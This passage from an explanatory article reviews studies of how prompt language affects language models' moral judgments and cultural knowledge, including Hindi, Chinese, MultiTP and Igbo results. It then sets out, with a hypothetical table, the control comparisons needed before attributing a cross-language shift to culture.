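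Disagreement among annotators cannot explain the Hindi result, however. People chose the two actions about equally often across the dataset, so a model that always picked the first action would have an F1 of about 0.67 for that action and 0 for the other, an average of 0.33. A score of 0.32 is therefore probably due more to models repeatedly choosing the same option, or often giving no usable answer, than to a different moral outlook. Two of the 13 models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2, were trained mainly on English. The larger Qwen3.5 models did much better than the smaller ones in Hindi and Arabic but only a little better in English, which also suggests that the problem is competence. The Gemma 4 models did not follow this pattern.

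A further test used questions labeled by Chinese annotators. If prompting in Chinese brought out Chinese norms, answers to Chinese prompts should have matched these labels best. Russian prompts scored highest, at 0.51, with Chinese, English and Spanish close behind. But random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two answers are equally common, so this result is weak evidence about whether the prompt language brings out particular norms.

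Farid and colleagues also analysed the written explanations of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B. The explanations appealed most often to consequences in five languages and to duty in Hindi. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts without giving it the moral outlook of that language's speakers. This conclusion agrees with the stable priorities in Li and colleagues' experiment, but it relies on another model's classification of the explanations, which a human expert checked for 40 examples in English and Hindi.

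An earlier project, MultiTP, covers many more languages. In 2025, Zhijing Jin and colleagues presented trolley problems based on the Moral Machine to 19 models in over 100 languages, and found that the models' agreement with human preferences varied considerably by language. The human data are grouped by country, so the researchers estimated the preferences of each language's speakers from the countries where they live. The Moral Machine ran in only ten languages, so the human baseline for most of the others reflects people who answered in a different language. A mismatch between a model and human preferences in those languages may therefore come from the baseline.

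### When the cultural knowledge is missing

A model cannot apply a local norm it does not know. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. Its 296 questions come from community sources and cover subjects such as proverbs, burials and what it means when a kola nut breaks into five pieces.

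The effect of language seemed to depend on the question format. Llama 3.3 70B answered 99% of multiple-choice questions correctly in English but only 46% when the whole prompt was in Igbo. When models had to explain the customs in their own words, only about 4% of the answers were correct even in English. Asking the question in Igbo did not significantly change the accuracy of the cultural content for six of the eight models, though several models became less fluent.

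This suggests that most of the models lacked the knowledge in both languages, although scores so close to zero could not have fallen much. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, with an average accuracy score that rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo, so a language can sometimes help a model retrieve cultural knowledge. One native speaker rated all the answers, and the study did not ask for moral judgments. Still, if a model's moral judgments change in Igbo and it cannot explain Igbo customs in either language, those customs are unlikely to have caused the change.

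### Comparisons needed before calling a shift cultural

Suppose researchers find the ten-point gap between English and Chinese described earlier, and then run more conditions with the same model and story:

| Prompt | Runs that call the report a betrayal |
|---|---|
| English | 60% |
| English, reworded in ten ways | 57–62% |
| English, translated back from the Chinese | 57% |
| English, for a user who lives in China | 59% |
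| Chinese | 50% |
| Chinese, for a user who lives in the United States | 51% |
| Finnish | 52% |

The gap is larger than any difference that rewording produced. Stating where the user lives hardly changes the result in either version, so the model's guess about the user probably doesn't explain the gap. The back-translated story scores within the range of the rewordings, so there is no sign that translation changed its meaning, though back-translation can hide distinctions that English does not make. The most informative condition is Finnish, which lowers the rate by eight points, so most of the gap has nothing to do with China. The remaining two points are no larger than the effect of a rewording.

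If the Finnish rate had been 60%, a cultural explanation would be more plausible, but the researchers would still need to check the model's competence. They can ask factual questions about the story in each language, such as who stole and who told the police. They can also ask the model to explain the relevant Chinese norms and have people from China rate its answers. To separate the effect of reading in a language from that of reasoning in it, they can pair each story language with each reasoning language, as Li and colleagues did, using an instruction that names only a language. Testing a second, independent Chinese translation would show how much the result depends on one translator's choices.

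Another check uses a language spoken in several countries. If a model answers differently in Spanish than in English, researchers can compare its Spanish answers with those of people in Mexico, Spain and Argentina. Where these groups disagree with one another, a shared culture among Spanish speakers cannot explain the model's answer.

The researchers also need a set of stories that people in both countries have judged. If culture explains why the model's answers change between languages, they should change most on the stories where Chinese and American people disagree most, and hardly at all where they agree. If the model is just more lenient in Chinese, its answers should change on all the stories. The people and the model should read different translations. If they read the same one, a harsh verb could change the judgments of both, and the researchers would mistake a translator's choice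 for a shared culture.
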